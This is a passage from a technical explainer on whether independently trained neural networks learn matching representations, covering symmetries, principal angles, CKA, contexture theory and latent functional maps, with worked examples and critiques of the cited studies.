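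It splits each network at the chosen layer into an encoder before it and a decoder after it. It assumes that all loss-minimising networks have the same outputs, and that the decoder roughly preserves small distances, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most 1 + L. The activations are then nearly identifiable up to a rigid map, with

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the model.

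When L = 0, both decoders preserve distances. If they also produce the same outputs, the activations they received must have had the same pairwise distances, so the two sets of activations differ only by a rigid map. The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows, and a stretch of 10% already gives ε = 0.46cΔ.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about the decoder. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is difficult to test, though they note that several popular regularisation methods push networks towards satisfying it. It seems implausible for an accurate classifier, because the later layers map all pictures of dogs to nearly the same output and so greatly shrink many distances. It is more plausible for an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct each input. Where the theorem applies, independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which activations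 vary independently, can reduce the remaining rotation to a reordering of axes and sign changes.

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* uses a different argument to derive a rotation between two models' representations. Contrastive image–text models such as CLIP have an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which both output vectors of length 1. Training raises f(x)·g(y) for matching image–caption pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. The argument first assumes that two models give the same dot products between images and a set of anchor texts, and between texts and a set of anchor images. If the anchors span the space, the proof for softmax models also applies, with texts as the outputs, and gives f̃(x) = Af(x), where f̃ is the second model's image encoder.

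Because the length is fixed, A must then be a rotation or reflection, provided that the images are varied enough. For example, in two dimensions, the matrix diag(2, 1/2) is neither a rotation nor a reflection, but it preserves the length of the unit vectors (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89). Images in those two directions would not rule it out, but an image in almost any third direction would. In d dimensions, ruling out every such matrix takes at least d(d + 1)/2 images, or 131,328 when d = 512. If the two models have equal dimensions, their text encoders must be related by A⁻ᵀ, which equals A when A is a rotation or reflection. The same map should therefore align both images and text.

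To explain why separately trained models would give the same dot products, the paper proves that their ideal scores agree up to a constant if both training sets come from one underlying distribution, filtered for images and for text independently. Real filtering can violate this condition. One of the tested models was trained on LAION-400M, which includes only image–caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as similar. This filter considers images and text jointly, and it also makes the model less independent of OpenAI's CLIP, with which the paper compares it. The models also can't match the ideal scores exactly, because dot products of low-dimensional vectors can only approximate them.

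Across three pairs of models, a map fitted on pet photographs nevertheless raised the cosine similarity of matching image activations from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. Photographs from 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit it. Unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks matched the images even more closely but transferred poorly to text. The cosine similarities for text should be read with some caution because the researchers subtracted the source model's average text vector and then added the target's. Text vectors cluster together, so adding the target's average raises the similarity by itself. Retrieval of the correct class is better evidence because it stayed high and hardly depended on this step.

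### Symmetries built into the architecture

Architecture also restricts how two networks with the same function can differ. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, define the intertwiner group of a nonlinearity σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

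If A is in this group, we can multiply the weights and biases before the nonlinearity by A and the weights after it by B⁻¹. The hidden activations change, but the network computes the same function.

For ReLU, the group contains only reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescaling. To see why, consider two neurons and let the first row of A be (a, b). We need

ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂) = B₁₁ReLU(x₁) + B₁₂ReLU(x₂).

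Setting x₂ = 0 and trying x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 shows that a cannot be negative and that B₁₁ = a. By the same argument, b cannot be negative. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the right side is a and the left side is ReLU(a − b), so either a or b must be zero. Each row of A therefore has a single positive entry, so A can reorder and rescale neurons but not mix them.

| Part of the network | Changes that neighbouring weights can undo |
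|---|---|
| Linear layer with no nonlinearity | any invertible matrix |
| ReLU layer | reordering with positive rescaling |
| GELU or sigmoid layer | reordering only |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | any rotation or reflection |

Godfrey and colleagues caution that layers joined by residual connections must all use the same matrix, and that the result does not carry over cleanly to the inside of a residual block.

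The residual stream of a transformer allows rotations because no coordinatewise nonlinearity acts on it directly. Write one block as h + W_out σ(W_in RMSNorm(h)), and replace h by Qh, where Q is a rotation. RMSNorm divides a vector by its overall size, which a rotation leaves alone, so RMSNorm(Qh) = Q RMSNorm(h), the property on which *QuaRot* (2024) relies to compress language models. Now replace W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. The nonlinearity receives exactly the same numbers as before, because QᵀQ = I, and the block's output becomes

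Qh + Q W_out σ(W_in RMSNorm(h)),

which is Q times the original output. The rotation passes through every block in this way until the final unembedding matrix undoes it. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Q never has to commute with σ.

The same Q must appear in the token embeddings, every layer and the unembedding, because all the terms in the running total must use the same coordinates. *ARO* (2026) emphasises this coupling. RMSNorm's learned scale factors would also break the symmetry, so one first absorbs them into W_in. *SliceGPT* (2024), by Ashkboos and colleagues, also absorbs LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the weights, after which any rotation is allowed. An arbitrary invertible matrix would not work, because it would change the sizes of different activations by different factors.

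Two trained networks may not be related by one of these symmetries, since training can lead to different functions or to different ways of computing the same one. Godfrey and colleagues compared 32 pairs of small image classifiers trained from different seeds, using a score that is 1 when two ReLU layers match exactly after reordering and rescaling. The average scores at four layers ranged from 0.44 to 0.62. Scores for rotations were higher, between 0.51 and 0.77, because rotations offer many more ways to match, even though a ReLU layer does not have that symmetry.

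Zhou and Klindt obtained a much cleaner result in simulations with sparse hidden variables, where each ReLU neuron learned to encode a single variable. Two such networks would differ only in the order and scale of their neurons. But their theorem requires exactly as many neurons as variables and a preference for small activations, and real layers don't necessarily meet either condition.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether symmetries account for the differences between separately trained transformers. They reordered one network's neurons and attention heads, applied a single rotation to its residual stream, and blended its weights with the other's. The loss barrier is how much worse the blends perform than the two original networks.

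| Alignment before blending | Barrier, image models (CIFAR-10) | Barrier, small GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Reordering only, fitted to reduce the loss | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Reordering and rotation, matched on weights alone | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Reordering and rotation, fitted to reduce the loss | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotations clearly matter, which agrees with McCann's results for Pythia-70m. But the aligned image models can still differ despite the zero barrier, because two different networks can blend well, and Theus and colleagues chose the alignment in the last row to make blends perform well. Aligning from the weights alone is the fairer test because it never uses the loss. It still removes most of the barrier for the image models and nearly two thirds of it for the language models.

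## Shared subspaces and the data operators that might explain them

Separately trained networks may match on part of a layer and differ on the rest, as Chen and Bonner's 20 copies of ResNet-18 did. Any claim that such networks share a subspace needs a condition beyond isomorphism, because any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic. The most useful condition is that the isomorphism preserve the value that each direction takes on each input.

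### Comparing spans on the same inputs

Each column of X or Y lists one neuron's responses to the same n inputs. Both sets of columns therefore span subspaces of the same n-dimensional space, and we can check directly whether these subspaces coincide. The span of X's columns contains every set of readings that a linear probe could take from the layer. If the two spans coincide, a linear probe can read exactly the same properties from both networks.

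Principal angles measure how far two spans are from coinciding. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one span and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. To compute the angles, we form matrices Q_X and Q_Y whose columns are orthonormal bases of the two spans. The singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y are the cosines of the principal angles. If we subtract each column's mean before computing the bases, these cosines are correlations, so the singular values are the canonical correlations.

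In the earlier example, a two-neuron layer separated dogs from trucks and large from small. Suppose that a second network also separates large from small, but that its other neuron separates middling things (large dogs and small trucks) from extreme ones (small dogs and large trucks). With the photographs in the order large dog, small dog, large truck, small truck, the columns are

- (−2, −2, 2, 2) and (1, −1, 1, −1) for the first network
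- (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) for the second.

Both spans are planes, so they are isomorphic. Their principal angles are 0° and 90°, which means the networks share only the large–small direction. The mean squared cosine is 0.5.

Unrelated subspaces also overlap somewhat. A random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space captures on average k/n of the squared length of any vector, so two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space have a mean squared cosine of 0.1. Their best-aligned pair of directions has a cosine of about 0.6, even though the subspaces are unrelated. When each input adds one dimension to the space, using 100,000 inputs instead of 1,000 lowers the mean squared cosine to 0.001.

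Principal angles do not depend on variance, so a direction along which the activations barely vary counts as much as the one along which they vary most. This avoids the problem that pooled scores tend to reflect only a few large components, but it also gives full weight to directions that may be mostly noise.

### Matching groups of neurons

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) compares spans while keeping track of individual neurons. A set of neurons in one network and a set in the other form an ε-approximate match if each neuron's column z lies within ε‖z‖ of the other set's span. Wang and colleagues chose spans because the next layer receives only linear combinations of neurons, so two sets with the same span can pass on the same information.

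The union of two matches is also a match, so every pair of layers has a unique largest match. To find it, we start with all the neurons in both layers, discard any that the span of the other layer's neurons does not capture, and repeat with those that remain until none are discarded. Every match is a union of simple matches, which cannot be broken down into smaller ones. If the same individual neurons appeared in different networks, there would be many one-to-one simple matches.

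Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers, using five seeds per experiment, and measured the share of neurons in the largest match. In most convolutional layers the share was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and output often matched better. The researchers explain the agreement near the output by noting that accurate networks must produce nearly the same outputs. Even there, neurons matched only in large groups, of roughly 85 or more in one layer.

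These results rule out near-exact copies of most neurons, but the networks could still share a subspace. At ε = 0.3, a neuron counts as matched only if the other network's span captures at least 91% of its squared length, so a neuron at 80% counts as unmatched. The result also depends on how neurons mix the shared directions with others. In the photograph example, suppose we rescale the columns to equal length and rotate each plane by 45°, so that every neuron mixes two properties equally. Each plane then captures only half the squared length of the other network's neurons. The largest match at ε = 0.3 is empty, although the networks still share the large–small direction exactly.

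Johnson (2019) raised a different objection in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, arguing that two networks can have the same outputs but no match at a hidden layer, and that their hidden spans may still be isomorphic, in which case we should regard them as identical. The last step relies on isomorphism alone, and by that standard a trained layer would be identical to random noise of the same rank.

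Johnson is right that equal outputs don't guarantee equal hidden spans, since later layers can discard or cancel part of their input. But the worked example doesn't demonstrate this, because its two networks have different outputs. Each network has two hidden ReLU neurons, and the inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both neurons in the first network have activations (1, 0) on these inputs, while those in the second have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three of the four neurons therefore match exactly, and the spans have dimensions 1 and 2.

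Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, reported much closer agreement. They compared classifiers, autoencoders and self-supervised networks trained on the same images, and found cosines above 0.985 between the "principal subspaces" of most of them. But each of these subspaces has only one dimension, spanned by the first left singular vector of the network's activation matrix, which has one entry per image. The second to sixth singular vectors showed no such agreement.

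A cosine that high can arise without any shared feature. Liu and colleagues describe no step that subtracts each neuron's mean. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so without this step the entries of the first singular vector all have the same sign and mostly reflect how strongly each image activates the layer overall. If the entries of two unrelated vectors vary around a positive mean with a standard deviation of 12% of that mean, their cosine is 1/(1 + 0.12²) ≈ 0.986. Liu and colleagues checked that the entries were not all identical, but a 12% spread would pass that check.

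### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

In December 2025, Kaushik and colleagues proposed a hypothesis about subspaces of weights instead of activations. For each layer, they stacked the weights of many models with the same architecture, subtracted the mean and found the principal directions. In about 500 vision transformers, 16 directions captured most of the variance. Projecting the weights of five further models onto these directions lowered their average accuracy only from 91.3% to 87.8%.

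However, most of the models are not independent. A caption in Kaushik and colleagues' paper describes the vision transformers as randomly initialised, but the appendix lists them as fine-tuned versions of a single published model. The LLaMA and Flan-T5 models are also fine-tunes, and the Mistral and Stable Diffusion collections consist of adapters.

Of more than 1,200 models, only 29 were clearly trained from scratch: nine ResNet-50 image classifiers and 20 small generators of 3D shapes. Two other sets, one of 20 StyleGAN2 image generators and one of five ResNet-50s, each include both models trained from scratch and fine-tuned models.

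The best evidence comes from the nine classifiers, which were trained on very different images, including photographs, faces, medical scans and house numbers. Kaushik and colleagues built a basis from eight of the networks and projected the ninth onto it without any further training. With a basis that kept 80% of the variance, mean accuracy over five such tests was 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original networks.

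This regularity among independent networks is real, but it concerns the shapes of filters. A convolutional layer has a small k × k filter for each pair of input and output channels, and the researchers treated every filter as a separate vector with k² entries. For 3 × 3 filters, the shared basis therefore describes patterns in a space of only nine dimensions. In 36 of the 52 layers they compared, a filter is a single number, which any basis reproduces exactly. If we mix a layer's channels with an invertible matrix, each new filter is a linear combination of the old ones, so it stays in their span. We therefore can't infer from a shared basis for filter shapes whether the channels of two networks encode the same features.

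The test on the 3D generators was weaker still. Its basis included the target model and kept 95% of the variance, so a close reconstruction was likely whether or not the models had anything in common. *Position* (2026), which argues for training generative models on network weights, calls the discovery of shared subspaces preliminary.

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, independently trained networks have nearly the same weight subspaces. One assumption is that training selects the leading eigenvectors of the covariance of each layer's inputs, which they acknowledge is unproven for nonlinear networks in general. Another is that when two networks' subspaces agree at one layer, the covariances of the inputs to the next layer also agree. A network and a copy with reordered neurons violate this second assumption, because their subspaces agree at the first layer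 but the copy's second layer receives its inputs in a different order, which changes the covariance matrix. Comparing spans in the space of inputs avoids this problem, because the order of the neurons does not affect a span.

### An operator fixed by the data

Two networks that have only their data in common might share a span because the data determine it. To make this precise, let x be an input and let a be its context, meaning whatever training pairs with the input: a label, a caption, a distorted copy or the next word. The conditional expectation operator T turns any function g of the context into a function of the input,

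(Tg)(x) = E[g(a) | x],

which is the average of g over the contexts that occur with x. T is linear, and it depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and contexts. No network appears in the definition.

Under mild conditions, T has a singular value decomposition, as a matrix does. It pairs functions μ_i of the input with functions ν_i of the context so that Tν_i = s_iμ_i, where the singular values s_i decrease. Averaging never increases a function's mean square, so, as *Learning Conditional Expectation Operators via Functional Newton Updates* (2026) explains, no singular value exceeds 1. The constant function always has singular value 1 and carries no information. The other functions have mean zero, and together they describe the whole association between inputs and contexts:

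p(x, a) / (p(x)p(a)) = 1 + Σ s_i μ_i(x) ν_i(a).

The left side is how many times more often x and a occur together than if they were independent. We can also compare two inputs by the contexts they share, using the kernel k(x, x′) = 1 + Σ s_i² μ_i(x) μ_i(x′), whose eigenfunctions are again the μ_i. Graph Laplacians, which describe how close inputs are to each other, are related operators.

For example, suppose the four photographs are equally likely and the context is a random crop. Suppose also that 95% of crops correctly show whether the subject is a dog or a truck, and 70% correctly show whether it is large or small, with independent errors. Let g be +1 when the crop appears to show a truck and −1 when it appears to show a dog. The average of g is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for a photograph of a truck and −0.9 for a photograph of a dog, so g has singular value 0.9.

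| Function of the photograph | Singular value s | Loss per neuron, 2 − 2s² |
|---|---|---|
| dog or truck | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| large or small | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| middling or extreme | 0.36 | 1.74 |

The last column is a training loss. Suppose we train a neuron ψ to respond similarly to two crops, a and a⁺, of the same photograph, while requiring its response to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that it cannot be constant. The average of (ψ(a) − ψ(a⁺))² is 2 − 2E[ψ(a)ψ(a⁺)]. Because the crops are independent given the photograph, E[ψ(a)ψ(a⁺)] is the mean square of Tψ, which is s² when ψ is one of the ν_i. For a single neuron, the loss is lowest when it separates dogs from trucks. For two uncorrelated neurons, it is lowest when they span the first two functions, so any seed that reaches the minimum gives the same plane.

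### Contexture theory

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, generalise this argument to many training methods. They say that an encoder with d outputs learns the contexture if its outputs span the same space as the top d singular functions μ_1, …, μ_d, excluding the constant one. They prove that an encoder minimises the loss in the example if and only if it learns the contexture once we average its outputs over the crops of each photograph. The same holds for a contrastive loss, for a standard method of embedding the nodes of a graph, and for classification with a class-balanced squared error. With ordinary squared error or a denoising autoencoder, the loss adds a weighting, so the best encoder spans the leading eigenfunctions of a reweighted operator.

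Suppose two networks with the same output dimension minimise the same loss of this kind on the same inputs and contexts, and s_d > s_{d+1}. Then their outputs have the same span, so an invertible matrix relates them. The identifiability theorem for softmax models reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that the two models make equal predictions. Here the data determine the shared span, and we could in principle compute it before training either network.

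Zhai and colleagues also prove that this span is optimal for linear probes if we judge an encoder by its worst error on tasks compatible with the context. Compatible tasks are, roughly, those whose answers we can predict well from the context alone. This could explain why networks trained with different losses might learn the same span, as long as training favours good performance on the same class of tasks.

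The theorems assume that the network can represent any function and that training finds the exact minimum. They cover squared-error and spectral losses, but language models minimise cross-entropy. A softmax model's dot products approximate the logarithm of p(x, a)/(p(x)p(a)), apart from terms that depend on only x or only a. This logarithm generally has different leading functions from the ratio itself, so the theorems do not carry over directly to language models.

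The operator also doesn't always determine a classifier's whole feature space. If every image has one definite label and the classes are equally common, the singular functions that describe the classes all have singular value 1, and the rest have 0. With ten classes and 512 neurons, the theory determines only nine dimensions apart from the constant. With 1,000 classes and 512 neurons, 999 nonconstant functions have the same singular value but only 512 fit, so any 512-dimensional subspace of their span is optimal. Two such subspaces chosen at random would have a mean squared cosine of only 0.51, so something other than the operator would have to explain closer agreement.

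Zhai and colleagues tested the theory on a small table of measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish. Each animal's context was picked at random from its 30 nearest neighbours in the data. They computed the top 128 eigenfunctions directly from the kernel and separately trained networks with 128 outputs, averaging over 15 random initialisations for each network size. At the best network sizes, the mean squared cosine between the span of the network outputs and the span of the eigenfunctions reached about 0.9. More than 80% of each animal's ten nearest neighbours were also the same in both representations.

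This is better evidence of structure than a fitted map, because the target was derived from the data without using the networks. Networks that closely match the same target must also agree with each other. If two spans of equal dimension each have a mean squared cosine of 0.9 with the target, their mean squared cosine with each other is at least 0.6. Making the networks wider or deeper helped at first and then hurt, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training larger ones. The experiment used small networks and a simple dataset, so it does not show that large language models approach their own operators this closely.

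The target also depends on which inputs the networks see. A longer treatment, also titled *Contextures* (2025), points out that changing the distribution of inputs can change the span even if each input keeps the same contexts. *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* (2019), an earlier work on the same kind of decomposition, shows that the largest singular value can exceed 1 if we measure functions under a distribution other than the data's own. Two networks trained on different mixtures of text therefore have somewhat different targets.

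Networks can share structure without training, as Chen and Bonner's untrained networks showed. Mahner and colleagues also found shared structure among untrained vision models. It differed strongly from the dimensions that trained models share, and it predicted activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex less well (mean correlation 0.16, against 0.36 for trained models). Evidently, the images and the architecture determine one kind of shared structure before any learning, and training replaces much of it with another.

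### CKA as a comparison of operators

Each network also defines an operator of its own on the inputs. With centred activations, let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. These are n × n matrices whose entries are the dot products between the activations for each pair of inputs. Rotating a network's activations leaves its matrix unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Linear CKA is the normalised inner product of the two matrices,

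CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the results, and ‖K‖² = ⟨K, K⟩. Other versions replace the dot product with a different kernel.

The relation to principal angles becomes clear if we write λ_i and u_i for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K, and λ′_j and v_j for those of L. Then

⟨K, L⟩ = Σ λ_i λ′_j (u_i·v_j)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. CKA therefore adds up squared cosines between the networks' principal directions, weighted by how much variance each direction carries. If all the nonzero eigenvalues were equal and the spans had the same dimension, it would reduce to the mean squared cosine.

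In the photograph example, the first network's eigenvalues are 16 for dog–truck and 4 for large–small, and the second network's are both 4. The networks share only the large–small direction, so their CKA is 4·4/(√272·√32) = 0.17, although their mean squared cosine is 0.5. A third network spans the same plane as the first, but with the two eigenvalues swapped. Its mean squared cosine with the first network is 1, but their CKA is only 0.47. Zhai and colleagues preferred canonical correlations because a linear probe can undo any invertible linear map, whereas CKA is unaffected only by rotations and overall scaling. Studies of whether agreement increases with model size often use CKA, so their conclusions are partly about how models distribute variance.

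### When similar operators give similar spans

Separately trained networks never reach exactly the same operator. They see finite data, stop before the minimum and may train on different samples. Whether they still share a span depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. Let S be a symmetric operator and S + E a perturbed version, and let γ be the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th eigenvalues of S. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds the largest principal angle θ between their top k-dimensional eigenspaces:

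sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/γ,

where ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector.

Suppose the leading eigenvalues are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.10, and that ‖E‖ = 0.01. For the first eigenvector alone, γ = 0.02 and the bound is 1, which allows any angle. The first eigenvector can in fact change this much, because a perturbation that lowers the first eigenvalue by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01 makes both 0.49, and then any direction in the plane of the first two eigenvectors can serve as the first. For the plane itself, γ = 0.38, so sin θ is at most 0.02/0.38 ≈ 0.05. A version of the theorem that combines both principal angles gives about 0.07. Two networks that approximate this operator would therefore share the plane almost exactly, but their first principal directions could be perpendicular.

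A near-tie at the edge of the subspace is worse, because the span itself becomes unstable. In the crop example, the kernel's eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values, are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.13. The dog–truck direction is safe because a gap of 0.65 follows it. But only 0.03 separates large–small from middling–extreme, so an error of about 0.015 could replace one with the other. The total losses are also close, at 2.06 for the best pair of neurons and 2.12 for the next best.

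Gaps this small are normal in wide layers if the eigenvalues decay smoothly. For example, if the k-th eigenvalue is 1/k, the gap after the 100th is about 0.0001, and the theorem gives an informative bound for the top 100 dimensions only if ‖E‖ is below 0.00005. The theorem describes the worst case, and typical errors have smaller effects. Still, it suggests that agreement should be strong for a few leading dimensions and then fade without a clear boundary. This would fit Chen and Bonner's finding that only a small minority of components were shared.

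The theorem also limits what we can infer from a high CKA. If we scale K and L so that ‖K‖ = ‖L‖ = 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2·CKA), which is 0.14 when CKA is 0.99. The bound on the angle is then below 1 only if the gap exceeds 0.28, so every eigenvalue above the gap must also exceed 0.28. At most 12 can, because the squares of the scaled eigenvalues add up to 1. Even a CKA of 0.99 therefore guarantees agreement on at most the top 12 dimensions, and often on fewer.

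Networks can share a subspace without sharing the individual features within it. This could explain why Liu and colleagues found that the second to sixth singular vectors disagreed between networks. With ten equally common classes, several of these vectors may have nearly equal singular values, so they could differ between networks even if their joint span were the same. Principal angles between the networks' spans of the first six vectors would show whether the spans also differ. Researchers who want individual features need a further criterion, such as the sparsity that SAEs impose.

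*Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (2025) aims to recover the leading singular functions individually and in order, rather than only their span. Two networks trained this way could share individual directions wherever the singular values are well separated. Where two singular values are equal, the operator does not single out any direction, so no training method that relies on it alone could make the networks learn the same one.

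## Mapping functions on one representation to functions on another

Contexture theory derives a network's leading functions from its data. Researchers can also derive such functions from the network's activations and check whether they correspond to those of another network. They compare the two sets of functions with a functional map, a tool from computer graphics for matching points on 3D shapes.

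### Linearity comes free

Suppose T matches every point in a set M with exactly one point in a set N. In graphics, M and N might be the surfaces of a cat in two poses. Here they are sets of activations from two networks. A function f on M assigns a number to each point, and T carries it to a function g on N:

g = f∘T⁻¹, so g(y) is the value of f at the point matched with y.

Ovsjanikov, Ben-Chen and colleagues, in *Functional Maps*, proposed in 2012 to work with this transformation of functions instead of with T. It is always linear, because

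(αf + βh)∘T⁻¹ = α(f∘T⁻¹) + β(h∘T⁻¹).

This proof doesn't restrict T, which can be highly nonlinear or even random. For example, if T sends point 1 to point 2, point 2 to point 3, and point 3 to point 1, it carries the function (5, 1, 2) to (2, 5, 1). The same permutation matrix rearranges every function this way, so the operator on functions is linear. Koopman operators are linear for the same reason. A linear operator between two networks' function spaces is therefore not evidence that the networks have anything in common.

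The operator completely determines T. It sends the function that is 1 at a point a and 0 elsewhere to the function that is 1 at T(a) and 0 elsewhere, so we can read off where each point goes. The operator is useful in practice because many conditions on T become simple conditions on a matrix. Any evidence of shared structure has to come from whether those conditions hold.

Most matrices do not correspond to any matching of points. For example, as Ovsjanikov and colleagues note, the zero matrix sends every function to 0, whereas a matching can only rearrange a function's values. Operators that come from matchings also preserve products, so the image of f·h is the product of the images of f and h.

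### How latent functional maps work

Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Functional Maps*, adapted the method to neural networks. It has six steps.

1. Build a graph for each network. Take a sample of activations, typically 3,000, and join each one to its 300 nearest neighbours, with edge weights that depend on distance. Most of the experiments measure distance by angle.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), where W contains the edge weights and the diagonal matrix D contains each node's total weight. The eigenvectors of L are functions on the nodes. Those with small eigenvalues vary slowly from neighbour to neighbour.
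3. Keep the first k eigenvectors of each network, usually 50, as the columns of Φ_X and Φ_Y. The k coefficients Φ_Xᵀf then approximate any smooth function f, and a 50 × 50 matrix C can stand in for a 3,000 × 3,000 one.
4. Choose descriptors, which are functions that ought to correspond. If we know a few matching pairs, called anchors, a descriptor can be each node's distance to an anchor along the graph. It can also be 1 on one class of inputs and 0 on the rest. With neither anchors nor labels, one can use a quantity computed from the graph alone, such as how heat would diffuse from each node.
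5. Let A and B hold the descriptors' coefficients in the two networks, and choose C to minimise

 ‖CA − B‖² + α‖Λ_Y C − CΛ_X‖² + β Σ ‖S_i^Y C − C S_i^X‖².

Here Λ_X and Λ_Y are diagonal matrices of eigenvalues, and S_i multiplies a function by the i-th descriptor. The last term favours matrices that preserve products with the descriptors, as a matrix derived from a point matching would.
6. Refine C by alternately using it to match points and recomputing it from the matched points with more eigenvectors.

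To match nodes, we treat the rows of Φ_Y C and Φ_X as their coordinates and look for nearest neighbours between the two sets. This can turn five known pairs into thousands of estimated ones.

### What the Laplacian penalty demands

The α term penalises C for failing to commute with the Laplacians. Ren, Panine and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Regularization of Functional Map Computations*, write it out entry by entry:

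‖Λ_Y C − CΛ_X‖² = Σ (λ_i^Y − λ_j^X)² C_ij².

If C commutes exactly, every entry C_ij is zero unless the two corresponding eigenvalues are equal. When used as a penalty, the term pushes an entry towards zero more strongly the further apart its eigenvalues are. Suppose the first network's eigenvalues are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.45, and the second's are 0.10, 0.42 and 0.80. The table shows the weight on each C_ij².

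| Eigenvalue in the second network | 0.10 in the first | 0.40 in the first | 0.45 in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.1225 |
| 0.42 | 0.1024 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| 0.80 | 0.4900 | 0.1600 | 0.1225 |

The functions with eigenvalue 0.10 can match each other without penalty. The second network's 0.42 function can match the first network's 0.40 function, 0.45 function or a mixture of the two with almost no penalty. The second network's 0.80 function has no close match, so the penalty discourages matching it with any function, including the one in the same position in the first network's list.

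Requiring C to commute with the Laplacians is restrictive. Ren and colleagues note that, for matchings between surfaces, the penalty is zero only if the matching preserves all distances measured along the surface. For graphs, if we keep every eigenvector, it is zero only if the matching turns one network's Laplacian into the other's. Arbitrary pairs of networks would not meet that condition. But latent functional maps use the penalty to guide the search for C, and Fumero and colleagues judge the result by how well it matches points, not by how nearly C commutes. The Laplacian also describes only the distances within one layer, so commuting with it would not show that the two networks compute the same thing in later layers.

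Ren and colleagues found two faults in the penalty. The first is that it can be infinite on smooth surfaces, because a surface's eigenvalues grow without limit. This does not affect networks, because the eigenvalues of a normalised graph Laplacian never exceed 2. The second fault does affect networks. The penalty constrains fast-varying functions as strictly as slow-varying ones, although the fast-varying ones are less stable. Correct maps between shapes spread further from the diagonal as the eigenvalues rise, forming a funnel. Ren and colleagues replaced the Laplacian with its resolvent, a bounded operator, which fits that funnel better. Fumero and colleagues kept the original penalty.

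### Recovering a matching from five pairs

The best results come from two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. Fumero and colleagues built the graphs from 2,000 words and tested the translation on 18,000 others. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the correct word's rank among the candidates.

| Known pairs | Rotation fitted to the known pairs | Functional map used directly | Rotation fitted to the recovered pairs |
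|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Five pairs cannot determine a rotation in hundreds of dimensions, so most of the information must have come from the similarity of the two graphs. The arrangement of words in each space was nearly enough to determine the pairing, which an ordinary linear fit can't show because it takes the pairing as given. However, the test was favourable because both graphs contained the same 2,000 words, so a complete matching existed, and both sets of vectors come from methods that learn from word co-occurrence.

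The last column of the table still uses an ordinary rotation, and an unrestricted linear map fitted to the recovered pairs did equally well. When fitted to the known pairs alone, the unrestricted map scored 0.77 with 150 pairs but 0.01 with 300. The standard versions of both sets have 300 dimensions, so 300 pairs is the sample size at which least squares predicts new data worst. Much of the functional map's benefit comes from supplying more pairs.

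The gains were much smaller on photographs of birds. With 5, 50 and 250 known pairs, a rotation fitted to the known pairs scored 0.00, 0.06 and 0.33, while one fitted to the recovered pairs scored 0.05, 0.24 and 0.34.

Fumero and colleagues also trained a classifier on one pretrained encoder's activations and gave it translated activations from another, a form of stitching. They described the method as highly effective with up to 50 known pairs. Maiorca, a co-author, is more cautious in the thesis, where the method clearly beats a directly fitted rotation on every dataset only with 5 or 10 pairs. The advantage lasts up to 250 pairs on three image datasets, but on handwritten digits and news articles the rotation does about as well by 50 to 100 pairs. Using class labels as descriptors also worked well without any known pairs, because the labels already indicate which groups of activations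 correspond and the classifier needs little more.

In all these stitching tests, the final step translates the activations with an orthogonal map fitted to the recovered pairs, as Maiorca states. The tests are therefore evidence that a rotation works well between these encoders and that graph structure helps to find it, but not that C itself translates activations better than a linear map. C did worse than the rotation in the word experiment, the only one of these that scored C directly.

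A rotation may also be slightly too restrictive. Maiorca compared autoencoders trained from different seeds, using 1,000 known pairs. On handwritten digits, the average cosine similarity between translated and actual activations was 0.94 for an affine map and 0.90 for an orthogonal one, compared with 0.09 without translation.

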